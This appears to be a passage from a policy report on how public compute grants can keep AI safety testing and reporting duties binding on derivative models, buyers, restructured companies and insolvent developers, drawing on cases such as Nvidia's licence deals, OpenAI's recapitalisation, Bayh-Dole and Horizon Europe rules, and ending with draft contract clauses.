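American regulators had not yet decided how to treat these deals in September 2026. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired several of Groq's executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. The US Justice Department soon began investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust review. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) puts the price at $17 billion; other reports put it at $20 billion. The department could seek a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal.

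Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and that a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. *规避反垄断审查？*, by 许, reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal nevertheless called such deals de facto mergers in a letter to regulators. The head of the Federal Trade Commission, which shares merger enforcement with the Justice Department, said in January 2026 that the agency was examining them too.

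Nvidia's agreement with Poolside, a developer of AI models for programming, is closer to Developer A's situation. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia would pay Poolside $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence, offer jobs to 109 of its employees and invest another $1 billion in the company. The three founders are staying. Poolside told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition" and "not an acquihire".

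The licence covers the software Poolside used to build its models, which it calls its model factory. If B took such a licence from Developer A, it could use the training code and the engineers to build a new model from random weights. Like model N described earlier, the new model would not be a derivative of M. Developer A would still owe tests and reports for M, although nobody would be improving it any more.

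Poolside also intends to distribute the $6 billion to its investors by the end of 2027. With its founders and $1 billion of new money, it should still be able to meet its commitments, but a smaller company might not. If Developer A paid B's licence fee straight to its shareholders, it could soon have too little money to run the tests. Company law limits payments to shareholders that would leave a company unable to pay its debts, but a promise to run safety tests in two years may add very little to the liabilities in its accounts. The state would have a better chance of stopping the payment if the agreement gave the remaining obligations a monetary value.

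### OpenAI's change of form

A change of corporate form usually doesn't affect a company's existing contracts. Under Delaware law, a company that converts from one form to another remains the same legal entity and keeps its debts and duties. If Developer A were a nonprofit laboratory and became an ordinary company, it would still be bound by the three promises.

However, the state may have chosen a nonprofit because it expected the laboratory to publish its work and put safety ahead of revenue. New shareholders would expect something else, so the state might lose both. That would not breach the agreement unless it required Developer A to keep its purpose. The laboratory might also move M into a new for-profit subsidiary. The old nonprofit would then owe the tests while the subsidiary ran the model.

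OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 shows how public bodies can attach commitments to a company's new structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later ran its commercial business through a company the nonprofit controlled. It wanted to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Investors are more familiar with this form, and Delaware senator Chris Coons said it would give OpenAI "the flexibility it needs to compete" (Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025)).

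OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and the power to remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

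The California Attorney General (2025) put similar terms into a signed memorandum and added some that affect later deals. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a transaction at the nonprofit's expense. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing.

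These terms are much stronger than anything in Developer A's agreement, but they have gaps. The memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit. Because the new company isn't a party, the attorney general has to rely largely on the nonprofit to enforce the terms within the group. The nonprofit's control lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. The notice requirement gives the attorney general time to object but no veto, although the attorney general keeps its existing powers under charity law.

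Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His criticism is a fair warning about relying on a board to enforce a promise. But the power to halt a release is specific enough that an outsider can notice if the committee never uses it when it should.

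The attorneys general could bargain because they supervise charities, and in Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. An agency that has given computing time to an ordinary company has no such role, so it would need to write a right of consent into the grant. Microsoft, which already had contractual rights in OpenAI's technology, negotiated new terms in the same restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verification of artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first, and gave up its exclusive position as a cloud supplier.

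### Insolvency

An insolvent American company can keep operating under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code while a court protects it from its creditors. The sections of the code that matter most for Developer A's promises are section 365, which lets the company reject contracts it no longer wants to perform, and section 363, which lets it sell property free of other people's interests.

Section 365 applies to executory contracts, which are those that both sides still have obligations to perform (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC*, 2019). Rejecting such a contract counts as a breach that occurred just before the bankruptcy began. The other party then has a claim for damages, which normally ranks with the claims of other unsecured creditors. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2019) calls rejection a critical tool for walking away from burdensome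 obligations.

Once Developer A has used up its computing time, the state may have nothing left to do, so the agreement may no longer be executory. This makes little practical difference, because Developer A could stop performing and the state would again have a claim for money. If the state values the missing tests and reports at $3 million and unsecured creditors receive 10 cents on the dollar, the state would get $300,000 but not the tests or reports.

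Rejection doesn't take back rights that the company has already granted. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019). Tempnology had licensed its Coolcore trademark to Mission. After filing for bankruptcy, it rejected the licence and argued that Mission could no longer use the mark. The court held that rejection "breaches a contract but does not rescind it", so Mission could keep using the mark.

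The state would therefore keep a licence to run M, or a copy of the weights that it had a right to hold, but it could not make Developer A continue testing and reporting. If Developer A had promised to publish M and had not yet done so, that promise would also become a claim for money. This is a good reason to take rights at the start of a grant instead of promises about what the company will do later.

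The same principle can help companies that left the obligations with a subsidiary. If A Compute went bankrupt and rejected its licence to Developer A, Developer A could normally continue to use M, because the bankruptcy code protects licensees of trade secrets, copyrights and patents. The state would have only a claim against the bankrupt subsidiary, while the parent kept the model, unless the state could show that the licence was a voidable transfer.

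Section 363 is more useful to an outside buyer. It allows a sale free and clear of an "interest" in the property if the sale meets one of several conditions, such as the holder's consent. Courts have read "interest" broadly. When American Airlines bought the assets of Trans World Airlines in 2001, an appeals court held that the sale cut off employees' discrimination claims against the buyer. A buyer of M would argue that any right the state held in M was also an interest. If the state had a security interest, the court would normally move it to the sale proceeds, so the state would get money but no longer have a claim on M.

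The state can object to such a sale and ask the court to protect its interest, but it has to act quickly. In *Precision Industries v Qualitech Steel* (2003), a tenant that failed to object lost its right to occupy a warehouse. In 2016, however, an appeals court refused to enforce a free-and-clear order against some owners of General Motors cars who had not received proper notice of the sale. Reorg, a financial news service, expected *Mission Product* to make it harder to sell trademarks free of existing licences, though that Supreme Court case was about rejection, not a sale.

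A sale order does not exempt the buyer from general laws that apply to its own conduct, so a statutory duty to test M would still bind it. For contractual promises, the state's position is similar under English and American insolvency law. In England, a liquidator can disclaim an unprofitable contract, and the other party can claim for its loss.

Insolvency courts allow all this because it preserves value. Buyers pay more for property that comes without old claims, which leaves more for employees and suppliers. A model that passes to a solvent buyer may also stay in service instead of disappearing. The state objects that part of the higher price comes from dropping the safety duties.

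### When restructuring pays

A company that cares only about money gains by leaving its obligations behind when

R > T + pF + S,

where R is the remaining cost of the obligations, T is the cost of the restructuring, p is the chance that the state wins a claim, F is the amount it would then recover, and S is the expected value of lost future support. R should include only extra costs. If customers would insist on the same safety tests anyway, dropping the obligation saves nothing.

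The following numbers for Developer A are invented. With three years left, the tests cost $800,000 a year and the incident reports $200,000, so R is $3 million. Lawyers and tax advisers would charge $600,000. The state has a 20 per cent chance of recovering $3 million, so the expected penalty is $600,000. Developer A has a 40 per cent chance of winning another grant like its first, worth about $5.2 million at commercial prices, and would lose that chance by restructuring, so S is about $2.1 million. The table varies one or more of these assumptions at a time.

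| Situation (invented, $ million) | R | T | pF | S | T + pF + S | Pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years left | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.3 | No |
| One year left | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | No |
| Foreign licence offer adds 1.5 to R | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 3.3 | Yes |
| Restructuring already planned | 3.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | Yes |
| No wish for another grant | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | Yes |
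| Insolvency, creditors get 10% | 3.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |

In the foreign-offer case, Developer A loses $1.5 million in revenue because of the ban on transfers abroad. In the insolvency case, the state is certain to win its claim but recovers only a tenth of it, and the company would be in court anyway.

The result depends most on future support, which would hardly matter to a start-up that had just received billions from a chipmaker. The planned restructuring is probably the most common danger, because the company has already paid for the lawyers and can leave the obligations behind at no extra cost. The state would then struggle to prove that anyone intended to evade them.

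A larger penalty would not by itself deter Developer A from restructuring in the foreign-offer case. If Developer A had to repay the full $5.2 million value of its grant, a 20 per cent chance of losing would raise its expected penalty from $600,000 to about $1 million. Restructuring would then cost $3.7 million in total, still less than the $4.5 million it saves. If better records also raised the state's chance of winning to 50 per cent, the total would be $5.3 million, more than the saving. Neither change would help much in insolvency, where even a $5.2 million claim that was certain to succeed would recover about $520,000, far less than the $3 million cost of performing the obligations.

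## How other public funding rules follow results to new owners

Public funders have long attached lasting conditions to research results. In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets small businesses, universities and other nonprofits own the inventions they make with federal money. In return, the government keeps some rights in each invention, even after the recipient sells the patent.

### Rights that stay with an invention

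The US Department of Energy's version of the standard clause (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) gives the government a free, irrevocable licence to use each funded invention anywhere in the world, or to have others use it on the government's behalf. Because the licence is a right in the invention itself, a company that buys the patent takes it subject to the licence.

The government can also "march in" by requiring "the Recipient, an assignee or exclusive licensee" to license the invention to another responsible company on reasonable terms. If the owner refuses, the government may grant the licence itself. It can march in if the owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into use, or is failing to meet health or safety needs or federal requirements for public use.

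Breaking a promise to manufacture in the United States is another ground. Neither the recipient nor a later owner may give anyone the exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the United States unless that person agrees to make the products substantially there.

The clause also requires the recipient to state in every patent that the government supported the work and has certain rights in the invention, so a buyer who reads the patent learns of those rights. A recipient that pays another company to do part of the research must put the same terms in the subcontract, and those terms then "constitute a contract" between that company and the department. This avoids the problem of privity, so the government can enforce the terms against a company with which it never negotiated.

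The duty most like incident reporting is weaker. The recipient must report, on request, how its licensees and any later owners are using the invention, but it has to get that information from the buyer. Developer A would be in the same position after selling M.

By late 2025, nearly 45 years after the act became law, no agency had ever marched in to force a licence. The National Institutes of Health had refused several petitions to do so over high drug prices, including one in 2023 about the cancer drug Xtandi. In August 2025 the Commerce Department threatened to march in on Harvard's patents, during the Trump administration's wider dispute with the university. The right may have led some owners to grant licences voluntarily, though nobody can count those cases.

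March-in rights would also be awkward to apply to a model. A patent publicly describes how the invention works, so a second company mostly needs permission to use it. To use M, the second company would need the 60-gigabyte file, and a forced patent licence doesn't require the owner to hand it over.

### Whether a model is an invention or data

The clause defines an invention as something that "is or may be patentable", or that certain related laws protect. M's weights probably don't qualify. American patents cover processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter, and in 2014 a federal appeals court held that a collection of data, as such, is none of these. In *Recentive Analytics v Fox* (2025), the same court rejected patents that merely applied generic machine learning to a new kind of data.

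A new training method might still be patentable. If Developer A devised one during the award, the government would have rights in the method, but Developer A could sell M's weights without transferring the patent. It is also unclear whether Bayh-Dole covers free computing time, because the act applies to agreements for research that the government funds "in whole or in part". A research award that includes computing time would probably qualify, but a voucher for time on a commercial cloud is less certain to. An agency that wants these rights should therefore state them in the agreement.

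M's weights fit the definition of data much better. Albemarle's *Federal Flow-Downs* (2026), a set of terms that a lithium producer must pass on to contractors under an Energy Department award, defines data as "recorded information, regardless of form" and includes software in the definition. Weights are certainly recorded information, though they are not obviously software, since they contain no instructions that a person wrote.

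Classifying M as data would give the state a copy of it but no control over a buyer. Under these terms, the government can use and share without restriction any data the recipient delivers, except material the recipient has properly marked as confidential. For trade secrets the recipient produced under the award, that protection lasts five years. The department can also order data from the project for up to three years after it accepts the last deliverable. If B bought M and withdrew it from the market, a state with these rights could keep running its own copy. But B would owe no safety tests or incident reports, because march-in and the manufacturing preference apply only to inventions.

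### The Energy Department's terms on new owners

The Department of Energy's *Updates and Clarifications Regarding Certain U.S. Manufacturing Requirements in DOE Funding Agreements* (2022) notes that Bayh-Dole's domestic manufacturing preference applies only to exclusive licences to use or sell an invention in the United States. This leaves a large gap, because a recipient that keeps its invention can manufacture it abroad without breaking the rule.

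The Bayh-Dole Act lets an agency change the standard terms in exceptional circumstances. The Department of Energy did this in its *Determination of Exceptional Circumstances Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2021). The new clause requires any product that embodies a funded invention, or is made using one, to be substantially manufactured in the United States unless the recipient can show that this isn't commercially feasible. The recipient may not license or transfer the invention to anyone who hasn't accepted the same requirements.

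The original wording also suspended the transfer of rights "until approved in writing by DOE" if the recipient or a later holder of rights came under a new controlling owner, or sold the invention or exclusive rights in it. DOE said it wanted to stop foreign companies from acquiring technology through share purchases, asset purchases and bankruptcies and then moving production abroad. These three routes are also the main ways M could come under the control of a company that isn't bound by Developer A's promises.

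Universities and small firms objected, and in March 2022 the department dropped the approval requirement for them. By default, a recipient with a new controlling owner must now keep complying with the manufacturing terms and tell the department about the change within six months. These recipients also no longer need approval to sell an invention, but the buyer must still accept the manufacturing terms. The Department of Energy's *DOE Modified Patent Rights Clause* (2024) keeps a competitiveness paragraph for these recipients.

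Large companies still need approval. Two older statutes give the Department of Energy ownership of inventions that large companies make with its money, unless it waives that right. The department's *Class Waiver of Patent Rights to Inventions* (2023) waives it for a whole class of awards if the companies accept the department's terms and, usually, pay at least 20 per cent of the cost of research projects. The terms that Albemarle was still passing on in June 2026 contain the older wording, which suspends rights until the department approves. If a large company breaks these terms, the department can demand title to every invention made under the award, without paying compensation.

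The department is in a much stronger position than the state that funded M, because it starts as the owner and gives up its title subject to conditions. Developer A owns M from the start and only makes promises about it.

Under the suspension clause, a licence is suspended if the licensee comes under new ownership. But if the original recipient is taken over and hasn't transferred anything, it isn't clear what the clause suspends. It might be the recipient's own title, or licences it granted years ago to companies with no part in the takeover. A state that copied the wording for models would have to decide whether a hospital using M should lose access because someone bought Developer A.

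The department has a separate rule for the award itself in the Code of Federal Regulations. A for-profit recipient must notify the department within 30 days of learning that a change of control has happened or is likely, and an official must authorise the change for the purposes of the award. If the recipient is a wholly owned subsidiary, a change in control of its parent counts too, so selling the parent of a company like A Compute wouldn't avoid the rule. The Department of Energy's *Standard Terms and Conditions* (2026) incorporate this rule and also require notice of insolvency within five days.

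If the official doesn't authorise the change, the department can suspend payments, demand extra reports or end the award. These sanctions have little effect once the project is over.

As a start-up, Developer A would fall under the milder wording for inventions and would have six months to report that B had bought it. B could copy M's weights in eight minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second.

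The manufacturing clause covers one case that an inheritance test misses. Model N, which Developer A trained from random weights on a commercial cloud, inherits nothing from M except the training recipe. If that recipe was a patentable invention from the funded project, N would be a product that Developer A made by using it. Assuming that training counts as manufacturing, Developer A would then have to train N substantially in the United States, but it still would not have to test N or report on it.

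### A federal clause that names weights

The department has since written terms specifically for AI. Fermilab's *Contractor's Obligations Regarding Funding Opportunity Announcement DE-FOA-0003612 Genesis Mission* (2026) sets out July 2026 rules for national laboratories and their partners in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science. The rules define an "AI Artifact" to include models, with their "architectures, parameters, and weights", as well as outputs and synthetic data.

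For projects that aren't open research, the recipient may not give non-public data, or rights in intellectual property from the project, to anyone under the control of a "foreign country of concern" without approval. These countries include China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus. For two years after the agreement ends, the recipient also needs approval before giving either to companies under any other foreign control. These restrictions continue after the agreement ends, and the recipient must include them in any subcontract that may involve non-public data.

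An exception allows a free, non-exclusive licence to the general public. This resolves the conflict between open release and control over transfers that would arise under Developer A's agreement, but it does so by giving up the control. A recipient that couldn't sell its weights to a Chinese company could publish them, and the company could then download them.

The transfer restrictions cover "Non-Public Data" and "Intellectual Property", which the clause defines as inventions, copyrights and trademarks, but oddly they don't use the term "AI Artifact". Unpublished weights should still count as non-public data, since the clause also treats anything generated while creating an AI model as "Model Data". It is less clear that the restrictions cover a derivative the recipient later trains with its own money, because they apply to what the recipient generates under the agreement. Coverage of a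 distilled model would be even easier to dispute.

The clause immediately ends all of a company's rights if the department decides that the company's financial distress creates an unmanageable risk of transfer to a country of concern. American bankruptcy law often bars courts from enforcing terms that end a contract because one party has gone bankrupt, though it makes exceptions, so a court might not apply this one as written. The clause also declares forbidden transfers "null and void", which may deprive a buyer of legal rights but doesn't delete the buyer's copy.

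Laboratories and their partners must also alert the department immediately if a change in ownership increases control by a country of concern. A purchase by an ordinary American company triggers none of these rules. The rules would have kept M's weights in the country, but a domestic buyer still wouldn't have to test M or report incidents.

### What Horizon Europe requires of a seller

The standard grant agreement for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, defines results as any tangible or intangible effect of the project, whether or not the law can protect it. That would include a model's weights, even if they aren't an invention and no copyright covers them.

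The detailed rules are in the agreement's *Specific Rules* annex. A recipient, which the EU calls a beneficiary, owns the results it produces and may sell them if the sale doesn't affect its compliance with the agreement. It must ensure that its obligations regarding the results "are passed on to the new owner" and that the new owner has to pass them on in any later sale. This flow-down clause covers any number of sales, so it avoids the problem in the Ural Caspian litigation, in which the seller's promise stopped binding anyone after the first resale.

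The seller must normally give 45 days' notice to the other project members that have access rights. They have 30 days to object if they can show that the sale would harm those rights. If they object, the sale can't go ahead until they agree.

The funder has its own right to object only if the call for proposals provided for one. The right covers a sale or an exclusive licence to a company established in a non-EU country not associated with Horizon Europe, and it lasts for up to four years after the project ends. The seller must identify the results, describe the buyer and its plans, and assess the effect on EU interests, including security and ethics. The funder then has 60 days to object or set conditions, and the sale can't take place during that time. If the funder asks for more information, the 60 days start when it receives the answer.

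A stricter rule applies when a call restricts participation for strategic or security reasons. The recipient then needs approval before it sells or licenses results to companies from ineligible countries and, in some calls, to companies controlled by those countries. The requirement covers non-exclusive as well as exclusive licences, and the annex sets no end date for it.

These rules have gaps that matter for models. Under the ordinary right to object, a recipient can grant a foreign company a non-exclusive licence without notifying the funder, and Microsoft and Nvidia took that kind of licence in their deals with Inflection and Groq. A share sale isn't a transfer of results, because the recipient still owns them. Recipients must report changes in their ownership while the project is running, but a buyer can avoid this by waiting until it ends. The duty to pass on obligations covers only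 existing obligations that concern the results, so a buyer won't have to report incidents if the original agreement didn't require it.

In the next table, M counts as a covered result under each set of rules. Developer A sells to B a year after the project ends. B comes from a friendly country that isn't associated with Horizon Europe.

| Rules | B buys M alone | B buys Developer A's shares |
|---|---|---|
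| Energy Department, small firms | B must accept the manufacturing terms | Developer A reports it within six months |
| Energy Department, large firms | Suspended until the department approves | Suspended until the department approves |
| Genesis Mission, non-open projects | Needs approval until two years after the end | B needs approval to get access to the weights |
| Horizon Europe, ordinary call | Obligations pass to B | Not a transfer |
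| Horizon Europe, call with right to object | Funder has 60 days to object | Not a transfer |

The Genesis terms best handle a sale of shares to a foreign buyer because they restrict access as well as ownership. Horizon Europe's rules are the best template for a sale of M alone because they can pass any kind of duty on to the buyer and to later buyers. None of the five sets of rules covers a model that B distils from M.

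### Who may control an AI Gigafactory

The EU has written detailed ownership rules for its planned AI Gigafactories, computing centres with the equivalent of at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In its July 2026 tender specifications, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking defines control as the ability to exercise "decisive influence", directly or through other companies. Control can come from a majority of shares, veto rights, the power to appoint managers, or a company's dependence on a lender or customer.

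One of its examples shows why a simple majority test isn't enough. One shareholder holds 60 per cent, four others hold 10 per cent each, and strategic decisions need more than 75 per cent of the votes. The largest shareholder can block these decisions but can't make them alone, so it may have control. A compute grant that defined a change of control as buying more than half the shares would miss many such arrangements. The test of commercial dependence could also cover some partnerships between a start-up and a large cloud company, if the contract let the cloud company decide the start-up's strategy.

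Each Gigafactory must have a lead company under EU control. The winners must meet the eligibility conditions throughout the contract and report any change in control immediately. If an ineligible country, or a company from one, takes control of a contractor, the contract "may have to be terminated". A public governance body must also authorise any substantial change in the legal, financial or ownership structure. The published terms of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge contained no comparable requirements.

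However, these rules bind the companies that operate the computers, not the developers that train models on them. Developers face only a check on who may use the machines. A customer from outside the EU that might raise concerns about security or strategic interests needs the governance body's approval for access, even if it rents the capacity through another cloud company. Once a European developer has trained a model and taken away the weights, the tender rules do not limit a sale of the model or the developer.

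The specifications include a promise that users will keep exclusive control of their own AI models. This is meant to attract companies that fear foreign governments could access their models. It would hinder a state that later claimed rights in those models, unless its agreement with the developer clearly provided for those rights.

### How a battery licence reached China

A domestic manufacturing term failed badly in the case of vanadium batteries, which can store wind and solar power for the grid. Scientists at the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory spent six years and more than $15 million of public money on a new design. In August 2022, NPR and the Northwest News Network traced what happened to the design.

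In 2012 Gary Yang, who had led the research, obtained a licence for his new company, UniEnergy Technologies. The licence required the company to sell a certain number of batteries in the United States and to substantially manufacture them there. Yang said American investors turned him down, so he raised money from a Chinese company, Dalian Rongke Power, and its parent. Production increasingly moved to China.

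In 2017 UniEnergy gave Rongke a sublicence to make the batteries in China. Yang admitted to NPR that his company had not met the manufacturing requirement and said neither the laboratory nor the department had ever raised this with him.

UniEnergy then transferred its licence to Vanadis Power, a Dutch company, in July 2021. Vanadis planned to keep making the batteries in China at first, and later in Germany. A manager at the laboratory asked UniEnergy to confirm its transfer request, and the transfer went through about an hour and a half later. NPR found no sign that anyone had checked where Vanadis would make the batteries, although Vanadis's website mentioned production in China.

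The department told NPR that its reviews often relied on companies' "good faith disclosures". Forever Energy, an American company that wanted its own licence, had repeatedly warned officials that UniEnergy was breaking the terms, but they replied that UniEnergy was complying. After NPR sent it a timeline of events, the department ended Rongke's licence and began an internal review of that licence and others.

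The department also pointed to its stricter manufacturing terms, which it had adopted in June 2021, a month before the transfer to Vanadis. Those terms applied to new funding agreements but did not automatically cover a licence from 2012. By the time NPR published its report, the department had already begun letting small firms such as UniEnergy give notice instead of seeking approval.

The stricter terms would have helped if they had applied in 2017. UniEnergy could have given Rongke a license only if Rongke agreed to manufacture in the United States, which would have defeated the purpose of the deal, and the owner could have lost its patents over a breach. But UniEnergy already had a manufacturing duty and ignored it without consequences because no one checked.

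That still seems to be the weak point. In its 2022 letter, the Department of Energy reassured recipients that it would expect to look at their licences only during formal compliance reviews, which had historically covered well under 0.5 per cent of awards. Suppose that is Developer A's chance of being caught and that it would then have to repay the full $5.2 million value of its grant. Its expected penalty would be less than

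0.005 × $5.2 million = $26,000,

while the safety tests cost $800,000 a year. Complaints from competitors would raise the odds, but only if officials acted on them.

A model would be harder to supervise than a battery. Rongke's production was easy to find because a battery factory is large and has customers and shipments, but B could run M on a rented server without anyone outside the company knowing.

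Yang's choice can reasonably be defended. If the department had blocked the sublicence in 2017, UniEnergy might have found American investors and built a factory, or it might have closed and left the design unused for years. Strict terms are less useful to the public if nobody will invest under them. A funder that expects this problem can grant waivers openly and ask for something in return, as the 2021 determination allows, instead of leaving companies to break the rules quietly.

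### When the state changes the bargain

The government agreed to replace Intel's obligations without any sale or evasion by the company. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises semiconductor factories, the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion in November 2024. The department was to pay in stages as Intel met targets for its American factories. The terms also required Intel to keep at least 50.1 per cent of its manufacturing business if it moved that business into a separate private company.

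In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel's shares. The government paid $8.9 billion for them, using $5.7 billion in grants it had not yet paid out and $3.2 billion from a related defence programme. Intel got the $5.7 billion sooner than planned. In exchange for the shares, the government dropped the project milestones and gave up its rights to share in profits and to reclaim the $2.2 billion Intel had already received. According to Reuters, the new agreement kept bans on using the money for dividends or share buybacks, on certain deals that would change control, and on expansion in certain countries.

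The government also received a warrant that lets it buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent. This discourages a sale by making it expensive for the other shareholders, but it doesn't prohibit one.

The case for the new deal is that Intel was short of money and behind schedule, and the public now gains if the company recovers. The shares also keep their value to the state if Intel changes its plans, which might otherwise have led to years of argument over milestones. But a 10 per cent shareholder can't order a company to build a factory, and the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. If a state swapped Developer A's promises for shares in the same way, it might profit from M while nobody ran the safety tests.

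Ordinary contract law allowed this, since the parties to an agreement can normally change it whenever they both want to. The towns and workers that had counted on Intel's milestones were not parties, so they had no say. Officials could not simply bargain away the ban on expansion in certain countries, because Congress had written it into the CHIPS Act.

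## Contract terms that would bind derivatives and successors

A state has the most influence over a developer before handing over the computing time, because a company that wants 2.1 million free GPU hours may accept terms that it would refuse once it has used the hours. Seven terms would close most of the gaps in Developer A's agreement. The sample wording for each is a sketch that assumes English law. "Continuing Duties" means the safety tests, the incident reports and the limit on sending weights abroad.

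### Which models the agreement covers

> "Covered Model" means M; any model or adapter made by changing, extending or combining the weights of a Covered Model; any model that the Recipient or its Group trains on the outputs of a Covered Model; and any model that another holder trains mainly on the outputs of M.

The definition refers to itself, so it covers a fine-tune of a fine-tune and a model that Developer A distils from an earlier distilled model. An outside licensee is responsible only for models it distils directly from M. "Mainly" can mean more than half of the text in any one training stage.

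British funders have useful wording for parts of this. STFC (2026), the award terms for companies working with the Science and Technology Facilities Council, counts "derivative works" among a company's results, but only if they are created during the project. Companies usually fine-tune and distil a model afterwards, so a compute grant has to drop that limit. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, defines a group in UKRI (2023) to include any parent or subsidiary "from time to time". Under that wording, company B would join Developer A's group on the day it bought Developer A's shares. If B then distilled M and skipped the tests, Developer A would be in breach, but B would not have made any promise itself.

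A second sentence deals with changes that add up:

> The holder of a Covered Model shall repeat the safety tests before putting the model into service if the total compute used to train it since the last tests, by anyone, exceeds 15 per cent of the compute used to train M, or if any of that training was meant to weaken a safeguard.

If four companies in turn each add 10 per cent to a model's training compute, the first does not have to run new tests. The second brings the total to 20 per cent and must test, which resets the count, so the fourth must test again. Each company therefore has to pass on a record of the added compute with the weights. A company that receives no record should have to assume that the total is already over the testing threshold.

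The wording still does not cover light fine-tuning that accidentally makes a model more dangerous. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but also make a hospital pay for a full round of tests after every small adjustment.

### Passing the duties to licensees

> The Recipient shall not give anyone the weights of a Covered Model, or permission to train on its outputs, until that person agrees in writing to perform the Continuing Duties and to obtain the same agreement from the next holder. The State may enforce each agreement directly.

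This flow-down clause is for ordinary licensing, for example when a software company takes a copy of M to adapt for hospitals. The licence must repeat the clause's last sentence, because the licensee never signs the compute-grant agreement. The state should also write to each licensee to accept the benefit of the promise. Once it has done so, Developer A and the licensee normally can't cancel the promise without the state's consent, under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999.

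The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, forbid users from doing anything that puts the university in breach of its own grant. This is a weaker kind of flow-down because it extends the funder's conditions to users but doesn't require them to pass those conditions on to anyone who later gets the model.

If one careless licensee leaks the model, the contract terms don't bind people who download the leaked copy, because they have signed nothing. The state can sue only the company that leaked it, and only if it can find out which one did. Giving each licensee a copy with slightly different weights would help identify the source.

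### Notice and consent before a transfer

> The Recipient shall give the State 45 days' notice before it sells a Covered Model, licenses it exclusively or sends its weights abroad, and shall not proceed without the State's consent. For a sale or licence within the country, the State shall consent if the acquirer signs an Assumption Agreement and can perform it. If the State has not replied after 30 days, it is treated as having consented.

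The standard British clause, used by the business research funder Innovate UK (2025), forbids recipients to "assign, transfer or subcontract" their rights or obligations under the agreement. Like other anti-assignment clauses, it does not cover a sale of the model's weights alone, so the sample term names the model instead.

The deadline protects the seller, since buyers lose interest in deals that wait on an official who doesn't reply. It should not apply to transfers abroad, where a missed email could amount to consent. The term also depends on the seller's honesty. A founder who is short of money might sell first and tell the state later, and a buyer who didn't know about the state's rights would keep the model. A public list of grants and a registered security interest would make it much harder for a buyer to claim not to have known.

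### Takeovers and licence-and-hire deals

> A Control Event happens when any person (a) gains decisive influence over the Recipient through shares, votes, debt or contracts, or (b) within a 24-month period, both takes a licence to a Covered Model or its training methods and hires at least a quarter of the staff who trained or tested that model. That person shall sign an Assumption Agreement before the Control Event.

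The second sentence is aimed at deals like Microsoft's with Inflection, which left the start-up independent on paper. If 20 people trained and tested M, a licence and five hires would trigger it. B could avoid this by hiring only four of them, or by hiring five and relying on what they remember instead of taking a licence. If B takes the licence first and makes its fifth hire a year later, Developer A has nothing left to withhold, so the licence should end automatically unless B signs within, say, 30 days of that hire.

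A share sale raises a more basic difficulty because the sellers are Developer A's shareholders, who never signed the compute-grant agreement. The state therefore needs a short undertaking from the founders and main investors that they won't sell control to anyone who hasn't signed it. A British company can also write this condition into its articles of association, which would let the directors refuse to register the buyer as a shareholder. Neither method suits a company listed on a stock exchange, because anyone must be able to buy its shares.

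### A signed promise from the buyer

> The Acquirer promises the State that it will perform the Continuing Duties for every Covered Model it holds or controls, and that it will not pass one on until the next acquirer signs the same promise.

This assumption agreement is the most important of the seven terms because in it the buyer itself promises the state that it will run the tests and send the reports. It should be a deed, since English law enforces a promise in a deed even if the person making it gets nothing in return.

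It should also take little extra work to arrange, because lawyers on a large sale already collect signed documents before anyone releases the money, and this adds only one more. In an asset sale, the state can release Developer A from future reporting once B has signed, which gives A its own reason to insist that B sign.

B might sign through a new subsidiary with no money. The state should therefore also require the company at the top of B's group to sign. If that company is abroad, its home courts may enforce an English award of damages but not an order to run tests.

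### A guarantee, and money set aside

> The Guarantor shall ensure that the Recipient performs the Continuing Duties. If the Recipient does not, the Guarantor shall perform them itself or pay for their performance.

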